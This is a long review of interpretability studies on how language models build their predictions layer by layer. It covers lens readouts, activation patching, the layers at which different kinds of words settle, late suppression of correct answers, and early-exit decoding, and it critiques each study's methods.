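The final normalisation removes the length of the hidden state, so the order of the logits depends only on the state's direction. In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) asked at what depth this direction begins to reflect the prediction in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

One experiment used 144 prompts of the form "Two months from March is". The researchers read only the logits of the twelve months, and on this measure Llama was right 95% of the time, Mistral 85% and Qwen 70%. They then steered the models in two ways, one layer at a time:

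- At the position of the starting month, they added the difference between the average hidden states for two starting months, such as June and March.
- At the last position, they added the difference between the average hidden states for two predicted months.

Changing the starting month had most of its effect in roughly the first two thirds of the layers, and changing the predicted month had most in the last third. Steering the number of months also worked only in the earlier layers. Haim and McNamee conclude that the models switch from processing the context to forming a prediction.

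Part of this pattern follows from how information moves between positions. Once attention has copied "March" to the last position, changing it at its original position can have little effect, as with " France" in the patching example. So the loss of effect at the starting month marks where the last position no longer depends on the month's original position, and the model could already have begun to form its prediction before then.

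The second part of the study used 1,000 Wikipedia passages for each of two lengths, about 15 tokens and 500–600 tokens, along with shuffled versions. The participation ratio measures how many dimensions a set of hidden states effectively occupies. With $\lambda_i$ for the variance along dimension $i$,

$$\text{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

This measure of dimensionality is 1 if all the variance lies along one dimension, and equals the number of dimensions if the variance is the same along each. For the full stops that ended the passages, it rose and fell in the early layers, then stayed fairly stable. For tokens that differed between passages, its profile across layers was broader and often had several peaks. Text in its normal order tended to occupy more dimensions than shuffled text.

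This measure doesn't involve the prediction, so the researchers also compared pairs of hidden states. For each pair, they measured the angle and the straight-line distance between the two vectors, and the KL divergence between the two output distributions, averaged over both orders. When the tokens differed, the angle did not correlate with the difference in predictions in the early layers, but a clear positive correlation appeared at about the depth where steering the predicted month began to work. Straight-line distance, which also depends on the lengths of the vectors, had no stable relationship with the predictions at any depth. For shuffled text, the angle had no stable relationship with the predictions either.

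To test whether direction causes the prediction, Haim and McNamee returned to the months. They replaced the direction of a hidden state with the average direction for another month and kept its length. In the late layers, making this replacement at the last position changed the prediction. Changing only the length had no effect anywhere.

The positive result is good evidence that the direction determines the predicted month. The failure of the length-only test is less informative, because all three models normalise the stream before every attention step, every MLP and the unembedding. Doubling the last hidden state therefore does not change the output, and doubling an earlier one only changes how much the existing stream counts relative to what later layers add.

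Replacing the direction at the starting month also failed in every layer, as Haim and McNamee had predicted. I find this puzzling. In the earliest layers, the vector at "March" contains little besides the word itself, so giving it the direction of "June" should be much like changing the word in the prompt. That should change the answer, unless something else about the procedure interfered.

### Collecting the options before choosing

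The months task tests one answer at a time. Other experiments suggest that models often raise several acceptable answers first and separate them later.

Gupta and colleagues tested models on four tasks with fixed options, including MMLU, a multiple-choice test with the answers A, B, C and D, and SST, in which the model labels a sentence as positive or negative. Each prompt began with four solved examples. In tuned lens readouts, the valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the later layers reordered them. On MMLU, the leading letter in Pythia-6.9B kept changing, with some preference for A in the middle layers. On SST, "positive" led on average until the last layer.

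The team then checked this result without a lens. They copied the hidden state at the last position of an SST prompt into the same layer of a run on a multiple-choice MMLU question. When they did this in an early layer, Pythia-6.9B still answered with a letter. When they did it beyond a transition layer, the model answered "positive" or "negative".

Only the layers before the transition, therefore, still replace one set of options with the other. The tuned lens and the patch gave different transition layers only for Llama 3 8B, apparently because the lens criterion required all the valid options to hold the top ranks. In that model's middle layers, the top tokens for SST often included "neutral", which isn't one of the options, and those for MMLU sometimes included a lower-case letter. The tuned lens therefore placed the transition too late.

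The patch doesn't show that the model collects the options before choosing one. A hidden state that already encodes "negative" would also produce an SST answer. Knowing how often the patched runs answered the SST prompt correctly could help settle this. If the model has collected the options at the transition layer but not yet chosen one, patching there should give answers little better than guesses, because the later layers can no longer attend to the SST sentence. Accuracy should then improve as the patch moves to later layers.

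Collecting the options may also be easy here, because the four solved examples contain the labels and the same labels are valid for every question in the task. The model can therefore promote them without using the question's content.

### Answers the model has already given

A request for three cities in France has many right answers, and the model has to avoid repeating itself. In *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*, Yan and Jia (2025) studied such lists in the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They asked for three cities in a country, three songs by an artist or three films with an actor, and kept only the lists in which all three answers were correct. The models produced correct lists for 70–73% of countries but only 9–14% of artists and actors.

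At each step, the researchers applied the unembedding to the separate outputs of attention and the MLPs at the last position. In the middle layers, attention mainly raised the logit of the subject, such as France. From the middle layers on, the MLPs raised the logits of all three answers the model would eventually give, including any it had already written. From around layer 28 of 32, attention lowered the logits of the answers already written, and the MLPs promoted them less. In the last few layers, both raised the remaining answers most.

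Yan and Jia call this promoting and then suppressing. These models seem to retrieve " Paris" again at the second step and remove it shortly before the output, rather than checking the list first and retrieving only a new city. A lens applied at layer 25 could therefore show a word that the model is about to suppress.

Two further methods link the suppression to the earlier answers. The first, called Token Lens, adds up the attention output that comes from one chosen word and applies the unembedding to the total. When the chosen word was already on the list, this total lowered that word's own logit in the late layers. The second method sets the attention from the last position to an earlier answer to zero and measures how the MLPs' output changes. With attention intact, the late MLPs lowered the logit of the earlier answer, which can only reach them through attention, and raised the logits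 of new answers. So having " Paris" on the list helps the model produce " Lyon" as well as avoid a second " Paris".

The researchers measured only the three answers the model went on to give, so the claim that the model promotes all possible answers goes somewhat beyond the data. Checking correct cities the model never listed would show how widely it promotes correct answers. The researchers also used only the first token of each answer, which for a song title may be a common word like " The".

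Yan and Jia did not find a clear split between attention heads that promote words and heads that suppress them. Heads that often promoted one of the relevant words also tended to often suppress one, which they take to suggest that recall and suppression may not be independent. But they counted a head as promoting or suppressing whenever its effect was more than one standard deviation from its layer's average. A head with generally large outputs would pass both thresholds more often, even if recall and suppression were independent.

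### When the late layers lower the right answer

Late suppression helps models avoid repeats, but it can also suppress the correct word. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) attribute language models' well-known failure at counting letters to it. They gave Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 2 to 9 billion parameters prompts such as "The number of p's in apple is". The answers 1, 2 and 3 were equally common in a test set of 10,000 prompts, so guessing would give 33% accuracy. The models did little better. Qwen and Gemma nearly always answered "1", while Llama spread its answers almost evenly over the three numbers.

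The models nevertheless hold information about the count. At the last token of the word, linear probes recovered the right number more than 80% of the time in most layers, for words they hadn't been trained on. They often did so even when the model's answer was wrong. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the probes' accuracy fell below 80% at the last position of the prompt, where the model has to produce the number, so some of the information doesn't get there.

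To find where the rest goes, Datta and colleagues took about 100 prompts that each model had answered wrongly. They used the logit lens to follow the gap

$$\Delta_p = P(\text{answer given}) - P(\text{correct answer})$$

through the layers. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the last two layers were responsible for most of the increase, with about 4% of the probability from the second-to-last MLP, 9% from the last attention step and 8% from the last MLP. In Llama 3.2 3B, nearly all of it came from the last MLP, at about 7.5%. Larger and instruction-tuned models showed similar patterns.

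The gap between the wrong and right answers can grow without the model suppressing the right one. Suppose that before the last layer the lens gives the wrong answer "1" a probability of 5% and the correct "2" a probability of 4%, and that the last layer raises these to 60% and 30%. The gap grows from 1 to 30 percentage points even though the layer promoted the right answer. Because the researchers selected prompts with wrong answers, the gap also had to be positive at the end. Activation patching gives some independent support for suppression. For one late attention head in Qwen, copying its output from a run with the right answer into an altered run moved the model further from that answer, by a modest 10–15% of the difference between the two runs.

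The probes learned from up to a thousand labelled words for each count, so a pattern they find isn't necessarily a number that the model has computed. Harmful suppression is most likely in a case like Qwen's, where the last layers favour a default answer and the evidence for the right one reaches the last position only weakly. Removing the model's last MLP and measuring any improvement in its counting would show how much of the failure that MLP causes.

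### The words below first place

The top word often stays the same for several layers before the output, but these layers still change the words ranked below it. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* mostly ends its analysis where the top word settles. *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea of a settling layer to the second through fifth ranks. Each rank settles at the earliest layer from which its token stays the same up to the output. In one of the paper's examples from the 48-layer GPT-2 XL, "toy" settles in first place at layer 44, "ball" in second at layer 45 and "ribbon" in third at layer 46.

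In one study, researchers applied the logit lens to 60,000 tokens from news articles and kept those whose top word settled within the first 85% of the layers. On average, the top five words settled in order of rank, though agreement with this order was only moderate for individual tokens. The researchers found a similar order in an image classifier and, for the first three ranks, in a speech recogniser.

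Lioubashevski and colleagues propose that the model works through a series of tasks, determining the top-ranked word before something like a switch turns on and it moves to the second. A simple classifier identified from a hidden state which of the first five ranks the model was working on with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing. They also tried to turn the switch on by copying hidden states between positions. In one text, the model predicted "artist" after both "wanted" and "the", settling on it at layer 25 in the first case and layer 40 in the second. When they copied the hidden state after layer 25 from the first position into the run for the second, "artist" settled immediately. Copying states from layers before the top-ranked word had settled almost never had this effect.

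These results can be explained without a series of tasks. A swap between the top two words changes both the first and second ranks, while a swap between the second and third words changes the second rank but not the first. The second rank therefore has more ways to change late. Lower-ranked words also tend to have closer logits, so a small addition to the stream can reorder them more easily. The copied state already gives "artist" a lead that the later layers didn't overturn in the original run, so it isn't surprising that the lead survives in a very similar context.

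The most important evidence against learned tasks is the researchers' own control, in which an untrained GPT-2 XL with random weights also settled its first four ranks roughly in order. They conclude that the order is built into the architecture. I think it may come mostly from ranking a vector that changes a little at each layer. The order was stronger in the trained model, though, so training probably contributes something.

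The lower ranks matter because many sampling rules choose among several top words. Lioubashevski and colleagues looked at cases where GPT-2 XL's first choice was wrong. The second choice was the correct next word 32% of the time if it had settled at least seven layers before the output, and 17% of the time if the last layer determined it. They suggest that an early second choice may be better founded, but early second choices may also be more common in contexts that allow only two or three plausible words.

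## How the layer at which a word settles depends on the word

A model needs little more than the last word to predict " of" after "The capital", while predicting " Paris" after "The capital of France is" requires recalling a fact. The model runs every layer in both cases, but " of" may become the top prediction at a much earlier layer than " Paris" does.

### Function words and content words

Gupta and colleagues tested this with 100,000 prefixes per model for each of six categories: determiners (such as "the"), adpositions (mostly prepositions, such as "of"), punctuation, adjectives, verbs and nouns. The model predicted the next word, and the language-processing library spaCy identified its part of speech. The researchers then used the tuned lens to find the earliest layer at which this word ranked first.

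In Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3 8B, which both have 32 layers, determiners first became the top-ranked word around layer 5 on average. Adpositions and punctuation were also early, while adjectives, verbs and nouns took until about layer 20. At layer 10, the top word in the lens was almost twice as likely to match the final prediction when that prediction was a function word or punctuation mark as when it was a content word.

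The average for determiners could be layer 5 even if none of them took the lead near layer 5. Suppose that three quarters of them lead after layer 1, because " the" is a common default guess, and the rest take the lead at layer 17. The average is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 17 = 5.

The example also shows why frequency and grammar are hard to separate. The common words that dominate the early guesses are largely determiners, prepositions and punctuation marks. A determiner can be the top guess in early layers because it is frequent, even if the model has computed nothing about the sentence's grammar. Gupta and colleagues themselves link the early appearance of function words to the tendency of early guesses to be frequent words.

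A better test would compare words of equal frequency but different grammatical roles. Some nouns, like " time" and " people", are very common, and some prepositions, like " amid" and " beneath", are fairly rare. If grammatical role matters in itself, rare prepositions should become the top prediction at an earlier layer than equally rare nouns. The test should also match words on the probability the model finally gives them, since determiners are often easy to predict.

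The same word can also settle at different layers in different contexts. In the GPT-2 XL example from Lioubashevski and colleagues, " artist" settled 15 layers later at one position than at another. Frequency and part of speech can't explain that difference. However, the researchers chose pairs for their large gap, so 15 layers may not be typical.

### Parts of speech in a smaller model

A master's project at the University at Buffalo found a similar order with the logit lens. Rathi (2026), in *LayerLens*, used 2,500 sentences from news, scientific text, children's stories, tweets and program code. These are the average settling layers in Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers:

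| Part of speech | Average layer | Words |
|---|---|---|
| conjunction | 22 | 950 |
| determiner | 25 | 2,246 |
| preposition | 25 | 3,437 |
| auxiliary verb | 27 | 1,433 |
| noun | 27 | 6,361 |
| verb | 27 | 3,673 |
| proper noun | 28 | 4,438 |

The order was similar in all four kinds of ordinary text, and for short and long sentences. But Rathi followed the word that came next in the text, whether or not the model predicted it. A word counted as settled at the first layer where its rank stayed exactly the same for five layers. If that never happened, Rathi assigned the word to the last layer, 28.

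This rule makes words that the model fails to predict appear to settle late, because a word in first place easily keeps its rank, whereas a word in 3,000th place moves up or down whenever a few other scores change. The correct verb did not rank first at any layer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 32.6% for determiners. If the rule counts the first of the five layers, no word can settle later than layer 24, so an average of almost 28 for proper nouns would mean that nearly all of them never settled. The table therefore probably shows mainly how often the model predicts each kind of word correctly.

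Rathi also compared the profiles of 11 parts of speech across relative depth in Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2. The two models' profiles for the same part of speech had an average cosine similarity of 0.897, ranging from 0.799 for verbs to 0.997 for conjunctions. Rathi takes this as a sign that the order is a general property of transformers. Testing that requires a baseline, such as the similarity between verbs in one model and conjunctions in the other. If the baseline is also around 0.9, the 0.897 average is weak evidence for a shared order of parts of speech.

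### Answers of one, two and three tokens

Gupta and colleagues also studied factual answers of different lengths, using MQuAKE, a dataset of 9,218 facts. They kept only correct answers, because it is hard to tell where a wrong answer ends, or whether it is an attempt at an answer at all. After "The capital of USA is", for example, a model may continue with "the best city in the world". These are the numbers of prompts for each token of the answer:

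| Answer | Pythia-6.9B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| one token | 1,397 | 1,868 |
| two tokens, first | 353 | 1,086 |
| two tokens, second | 2,085 | 2,378 |
| three tokens, first | 409 | 353 |
| three tokens, second | 846 | 756 |
| three tokens, third | 924 | 724 |

Single-token answers became the top-ranked token around layer 15 in Pythia and layer 20 in Llama. The first token of a longer answer took until about layer 25 in both models. In Pythia's three-token answers, the first token reached the top rank at about layer 27 on average, the second at about layer 20 and the third at about layer 12.

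We'd expect the drop from 27 to 12, because once " New York" is in the input, " City" is a likely continuation almost regardless of the question. The size of the drop is less certain because the prompt counts differ between positions, so the averages don't come from the same set of facts. Following the same answers from first token to last would remove this problem.

It is less obvious why a single-token answer should appear earlier than the first token of a longer one. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the model has to anticipate the later tokens before it can produce the first. This is possible, since models sometimes do represent words in advance, but the two groups of answers also differ in other ways:

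- Single-token answers are frequent words by construction. The first token of a longer answer may be a much rarer continuation, which the model is unlikely to guess early.
- The questions may differ. A country or a language is often one token and comes from a short list of options, while a person's name is usually longer and has far more competitors.
- Many names can share a first token, so the model may have to separate several people or places that begin in the same way.

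Wrong answers provide some evidence against the anticipation account. Gupta and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 to find wrong answers that were real attempts at a fact and to mark where each one ended. Among these, multi-token answers no longer needed more layers than single-token ones. If anticipating further tokens always took extra layers, multi-token wrong answers should need them too. The researchers suggest that recalling a wrong fact takes less effort. Another possibility is that wrong answers are often well-known names like "New York", whose first token is common.

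A good control would compare one-token answers with longer answers that start with the same token. "Amman is the capital of" should lead to " Jordan", and "The film Get Out was directed by" should lead to " Jordan Peele". The frequency of the token " Jordan" is the same in both cases, but only the second answer needs more tokens after it. If the anticipation account is right, then across many such pairs, matched on the final probability of the shared token, the token should appear at a later layer in the longer answers. Another test, which would take more compute, is to train two models on the same text with vocabularies that differ only in whether certain names are one token or two.

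### Taking the lead and keeping it

The layer numbers from Gupta and colleagues all mark when a word first becomes the top prediction, which can be well before it settles. When they instead recorded the last time a word became the top prediction, the order of the parts of speech and the pattern for factual answers stayed qualitatively the same. The order is therefore more trustworthy than the layer numbers. Layer 5, in particular, is a poor estimate of when a determiner settles.

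Hu (2026), in *Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation*, used the logit lens to measure settling layers, in the strict sense, in six models with between 7 and 21 billion parameters. The models were Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and three models trained on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning or films, always choosing the most probable token.

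In five of the six models, more than half of the tokens settled in the top quarter of the layers. The share ranged from 33% in Llama 3.1 8B to 85% in gpt-oss-20B. The median settling depth in gpt-oss-20B was 0.87, which is layer 20 of its 24 layers (numbered 0 to 23). In most models the mean was lower than the median because a few tokens settled much earlier than the rest.

These results don't establish whether further training after pretraining delays settling, because the six models differ in both their training and the text they wrote. Llama 3.1 8B is the only one without such training, but in one run of 2,048 tokens it also fell into a short loop and used only 45 different tokens, while one of the DeepSeek-trained models used 648. A model can continue a loop by copying earlier text, which may let its predictions settle sooner. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, since gpt-oss-20B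 also repeated itself heavily in some runs and still settled latest. Running all six models on the same fixed text would separate the effect of the model from the effect of the text.

Hu also found that the entropy of the lens output falls around the middle of the network, well before the top word settles. The model seems to narrow the candidates to a few words first and fix their order much later. This would fit the earlier results on multiple-choice questions, in which the valid options all ranked near the top before one of them settled in first place.

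### Late revision as a sign of effort

If easy words settle early, the share of late-settling tokens might indicate how hard a model is working on a problem. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, tested this idea on models that write out long reasoning before they answer. They compared the logit lens distribution $q$ at each layer with the final distribution $p$, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

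$$\text{JSD}(p, q) = H\!\left(\frac{p+q}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p) - \frac{1}{2}H(q)$$

The divergence, measured in bits, ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no words. A token counts as "deep-thinking" if its divergence first falls to 0.5 or below in roughly the last 15% of the layers, which means layer 31 or later in a 36-layer model. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of tokens in a response that are deep-thinking.

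Chen and colleagues' formula uses the smallest divergence so far, so a token counts as settled the first time its divergence crosses the threshold, although they call this a strict notion of settling. If the divergences at five layers are 0.9, 0.4, 0.7, 0.6 and 0, the token counts as settled at layer 2, even though its distribution moves away from the final one again at layer 3.

In an example from gpt-oss-120B, predictions for words like "and" and "is" came close to their final distribution in early layers, while predictions for the results after "+" and "=" did so in late layers. The answer "13" appeared in earlier layers once the model had already written it, so the same token can need different numbers of layers in different contexts.

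The main test covered eight model variants and four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, with 25 responses per question. For each combination of model and question set, the researchers sorted the responses into five groups by deep-thinking ratio and calculated each group's average accuracy. The correlation between deep-thinking ratio and accuracy averaged 0.687 and was positive in 30 of 32 combinations. Accuracy's correlation with the best measure of the model's confidence averaged 0.605, and its correlation with response length averaged −0.594, so longer responses tended to be wrong more often.

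A correlation over five groups can easily be large by chance, but 30 positive results out of 32 are harder to explain that way. It is less clear that the ratio measures effort, since it may partly reflect how confident the final prediction is. Suppose the lens gives four words 25% each at an early layer. This distribution diverges by 0.46 bits from a confident final distribution, with 97% on one word and 1% on each of the others, but by only 0.02 bits from a hesitant one, with 40% on one word and 20% on each of the others. A confident final prediction is therefore further from the early distribution and tends to count as settling late.

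The total number of late-revised tokens can also rank two responses differently from the ratio. In one pair of responses to the same question, the correct one had 3,725 tokens and a ratio of 19.0%, or about 700 late-revised tokens. The wrong one had 27,724 tokens and a ratio of 13.9%, or about 3,900 late-revised tokens. If each such token represents extra effort, the model put far more effort into the wrong answer.

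At a higher reasoning level, gpt-oss-120B was more accurate but had a lower ratio. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model then spreads its computation over more tokens, and they warn that the ratio may not be comparable between models or settings.

Within one model and setting, the ratio may still help choose among responses. The team generated 48 responses per question, kept the half with the highest ratio in their first 50 tokens, and took a majority vote. For gpt-oss-120B at medium effort, this scored 94.7% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 92.7% for a vote among all 48. It also used about half the compute. The test has 30 questions, so the two-point difference amounts to less than one question. A vote among a random half would show how much of the saving comes from the ratio.

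The four studies of depth use different definitions, so a layer number from one can't be compared directly with a number from another:

| Study | What it follows | Lens | Layer it records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | the model's final top word | tuned | where the word first leads |
| Rathi | the next word in the text | logit | where its rank first holds for five layers |
| Hu | the model's final top word | logit | from where it leads up to the output |
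| Chen and colleagues | the whole distribution | logit | where it first comes close to the final one |

### Stopping the computation early

A program could save computation by skipping the layers that remain once a word has settled, a technique called early exit. In the dense models that Hu studied, which use all their weights for every token, the layers above the mean settling layer contained 7–24% of the parameters. That share differed by a factor of up to 1.8 between subjects. Hu describes the share as an upper bound on what an ideal exit rule could skip on average.

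A rule for stopping early has to decide when to stop without knowing the final word. Match rates at intermediate layers are less useful for this than they look, because researchers calculate them after sorting predictions by their final word. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 predictions end in a function word, and that in 160 of those 200 the lens already shows the right word at layer 10. The match rate for function words is then 80%. But if a function word leads at layer 10 in 500 of the 1,000 predictions, a program that stops there whenever it finds one will be right in only 160 of those 500, or 32%.

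Wei, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Diminishing Returns of Early-Exit Decoding in Modern LLMs*, removed part of this difficulty by giving the exit rule information from the final layer. The model stopped at the first layer whose logits had a high enough cosine similarity to the final ones. For each model, the researchers chose the threshold that skipped the most layers while losing no more than five percentage points of accuracy. They used 100 questions each from MMLU and GSM8K, a test of school mathematics:

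| Model | Layers skipped, MMLU | Layers skipped, GSM8K | Suitability score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 4.69% | 2.13% | 0.52 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18% | 0.04% | 0.46 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.32% | 0.18% | 0.47 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 0% | 0.36 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.10% | 0.62% | 0.51 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 7.26% | 4.48% | 0.59 |

These savings are tiny, even using information from the final layer. But larger savings are possible, because the rule requires more than an unchanged top word. In the three-word model, " Paris" is the top word from layer 2 on, so stopping there would give the same word. The cosine similarity between the logits after layers 2 and 3 is 0.98, so a rule that requires 0.99 would run layer 3 without changing the word. This may be one reason why Hu's estimates are much higher.

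gpt-oss-20B also shows how little the similarity of the logits says about the top word. Wei and colleagues found that its logits resemble the final ones throughout the network, which makes it look well suited to early exit. Yet in Hu's tests, its top word settled later than in any other model. Both can be true, because the similarity covers about 200,000 vocabulary items, and the leading words can change places without affecting it much.

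The suitability score combines similarity with the share of layers left to skip. With $\tilde S_\ell$ for the similarity at layer $\ell$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and $L$ for the number of layers, it is the average over all layers before the last of

$$A_\ell = \tilde S_\ell^{\,\alpha}\left(\frac{L-\ell}{L}\right)^{1-\alpha}$$

where $\alpha$ sets the weight of similarity against speed. A model can score well if its similarity is moderate everywhere, even if no layer before the last few is good enough for an exit. Qwen3 8B scores almost as high as Llama 2 7B but skips far fewer layers. Wei and colleagues use the score to argue that early exit suits larger models better, and models with further training after pretraining less well. Those conclusions are only as reliable as the score.

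Their claim that newer models are less suitable holds for Llama, where the possible savings almost vanished after Llama 2. But Qwen3 scores higher than Qwen2, and gpt-oss-20B, one of the newest models in the table, has the highest score and the largest savings.

Other exit rules have done better on older models. Lioubashevski and colleagues trained a classifier to detect when the top word has settled, and stopped GPT-2 XL at that layer. The model predicted the next word of news articles correctly 40.0% of the time with a speedup of 1.185, or about 16% fewer layers. A rule based on the gap between the two highest probabilities reached 35.9% with a speedup of 1.126.

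Rathi's early-exit simulation on Qwen3-0.6B gave the same prediction as the full model in 95.7% of cases but saved only 5.1% of the computation. Much of the agreement is automatic, because a prediction that exits at the last layer has used the full model. Nearly all proper nouns exited there, so their predictions matched in 100% of cases but saved no computation. For conjunctions, the simulation saved 21.2% of the computation but changed 15.4% of the predictions.

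None of these estimates accounts for all the drawbacks of skipping layers. Later positions attend to the current position in every layer, so the model still needs keys and values for the layers it skipped. It has to compute them afterwards or substitute something, such as a copy of the hidden state at the exit. Lioubashevski and colleagues let the remaining layers run as usual in their test, and Rathi did not measure how a frozen state would affect later words.

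Exiting early once the top word has settled is enough only if the program always picks the top word. Sampling also depends on lower-ranked words, which usually settle later. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that training a model with extra output heads at intermediate layers can improve early exit. But such training changes the hidden states, so words may not settle at the same layers as in an ordinary model.

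## Whether the pattern holds across model families

When studies of two different models disagree, the models may work differently, or the researchers may have measured different things. Most experiments so far used one or two families, with prompts, lenses and thresholds that suited those models. A comparison between families has to keep many more of these choices the same across models.

### What a fair comparison needs

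The target words have to be single tokens in every tokenizer. In *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?*, Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) tested 29 GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Qwen and Llama 3 models on short family stories. In one story, Michael has a son, John, whose sister is Elizabeth. The story ends with "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", and the answer is " daughter". The researchers allowed fourteen answers, such as " niece" and " grandson", and left out in-laws because most of the models need several tokens for those.

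Every model should also get the same prompts. Researchers often keep only the prompts that a model answers correctly, so each model ends up with its own set. Keeping only the prompts that all the models answer correctly fixes this but leaves an easier set. If researchers include wrong answers too, a model that makes more mistakes may seem to settle slightly later for that reason alone. According to *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics* (2025), wrong answers tended to settle later in five Llama, Vicuna and Mistral models. The correlation was positive in 97% of cases but mostly weak.

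The criterion matters more than either of these. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked for the depth at which Qwen2.5 models stop building features and start refining a prediction. (This is not the Hu who measured settling layers in six models.) For the 32-billion-parameter instruct model on HellaSwag, they got three answers:

| Criterion | Layer (from 0) of 64 | Relative depth |
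|---|---|---|
| layers switch from erasing parts of the stream to strengthening them | 43 | 0.69 |
| KL divergence of the logit lens from the output falls below half its maximum | 60 | 0.95 |
| overlap between the lens's top five tokens and the final five exceeds 0.3 | 61 | 0.97 |

If one team applied the first criterion to Llama and another applied the third to Qwen, they could report a large difference between the families that doesn't exist.

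A fair comparison also needs a lens that works equally well on each model. The logit lens works well on GPT-2 but fails in the early layers of several other models, so a comparison based on it alone favours GPT-2. Researchers can check for this bias by repeating the analysis with a tuned lens. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) did this in an exploratory check on 100 held-out prompts and found no sign that switching lenses changed the results much.

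Even a good lens only reads the hidden state, so comparing model families also requires an intervention, such as activation patching. Patching doesn't require the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the unembedding.

Software differences can also make layers hard to compare across studies. According to a reply to the forum post *I analyzed hidden-state dynamics across 7 open-weight LLMs*, some software counts the embedding as layer 0, so the same number can refer to neighbouring layers in two studies. Some software also returns the last hidden state after the final normalisation instead of before it.

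### Layer 5 of 12 and layer 5 of 80

Relative depth makes models of different sizes easier to compare, but it can also create an apparent difference between them. Suppose a 12-layer model and an 80-layer model both finish combining two word pieces at layer 5. The relative depth is 5/12 = 0.42 in the smaller model and 5/80 = 0.06 in the larger one, so on a plot of relative depth the larger model seems to finish almost seven times as early, although both needed the same number of layers. If we used 0.42 to find the same step in the larger model, we would look around layer 33, which is 28 layers too late.

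Comparing layers by absolute depth causes the opposite error when a step occurs at later layers in deeper models. If a prediction settles at layer 10 of the 12-layer model, the matching layer in the 80-layer model is about 67. Layer 10 of the larger model may still be processing the input.

Some steps seem to happen at the same layer number across models, and others at the same relative depth. Pythia 1B and Pythia 6.9B assemble two-piece words by the same layer, although one has 16 layers and the other 32. The switch from a country to its capital came roughly two thirds of the way up in models of very different depths. Studies should therefore report both the layer number and the relative depth, and say whether they count layers from 0 or 1. If counting starts at 0, layer 5 is the sixth layer, which changes its relative depth from 0.42 to 0.50 in a 12-layer model but only from 0.06 to 0.08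 in an 80-layer one.

### Family relations in five families

The study by Curth and colleagues meets most of these requirements. At the last position of each story, they applied the logit lens after every layer and added up the probabilities of the fourteen relation words. In every model, this total became very high around two thirds of the way through the layers. The exact depth was similar within a family but differed between families. This happened earliest in Phi-4 and latest in the Qwen2.5 models, while the Pythia models followed no regular order.

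A high total shows that the model is about to output the name of a relation, but not that the relation is correct. Most of the smaller models performed poorly on the task, so this result concerns how models narrow the options, not how they choose among them.

The late rise in Qwen2.5 could be an artifact of the logit lens, but patching gives some support for a real difference. The researchers changed one relation in a story and then copied in hidden states from the original run. In longer stories, information about the first relation finished reaching the last position later in Qwen2.5 than in Phi. However, they patched only some of the models, with at most 30 examples per setting.

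In almost all models, the total dipped again in the last layers, and entropy rose. The most extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning, a model trained to write out its reasoning. On the longest stories, its top word was correct up to 50% of the time in intermediate layers but only 10% of the time at the output, where the top prediction was often a blank line to fill in. Curth and colleagues suspect that this is partly because they did not use the chat format the model is designed for. The same prompt can therefore match the format one model was trained on but not another's.

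### Ambiguous words in three models

Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, compared GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). They used words with unrelated meanings, such as "bank", and words whose meanings have drifted apart, such as "mouse". For each pair of contexts, they copied the hidden state after one layer from the first run into the second, and vice versa. They then measured what share of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the context that the state came from. These are the averages for words with unrelated meanings, with a range where the two directions differed:

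| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.34 | 0.77–0.79 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28–0.34 | 0.73–0.78 | 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.23–0.24 | 0.66–0.69 | 0.95 |

The three rows look alike, but the method largely determines the values in the first and last columns. The two runs have the same word at the same position, so their earliest hidden states hardly differ, and copying one into the other run changes little. The early values probably reflect the overlap between the two contexts without any patch, which the selection rule allows to be as high as 0.4. In the last layer, copying the hidden state at the prediction position also copies the prediction.

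In the middle column, the layer groups don't match across models. Scott and colleagues set the boundaries after looking at their lens results. The middle group runs from 33% to 75% of the way up in GPT-2, from 25% to 61% in Llama, and from 23% to 77% in Qwen. Qwen's lower value might come from this grouping. Scott and colleagues also selected the word pairs separately for each model, with 66 for GPT-2, 74 for Llama, and 86 for Qwen.

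A more basic problem is that some of the sentences put the clue after the ambiguous word. The paper's example for the patching test is "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The hidden state at "bank" must be the same in both, because the sentences are identical up to that word and the mask hides everything after it. If the researchers copied that state, nothing could change, and if they copied a later one, they transferred information about "money" or "fishing". A fairer test would put the clue before the ambiguous word in every pair.

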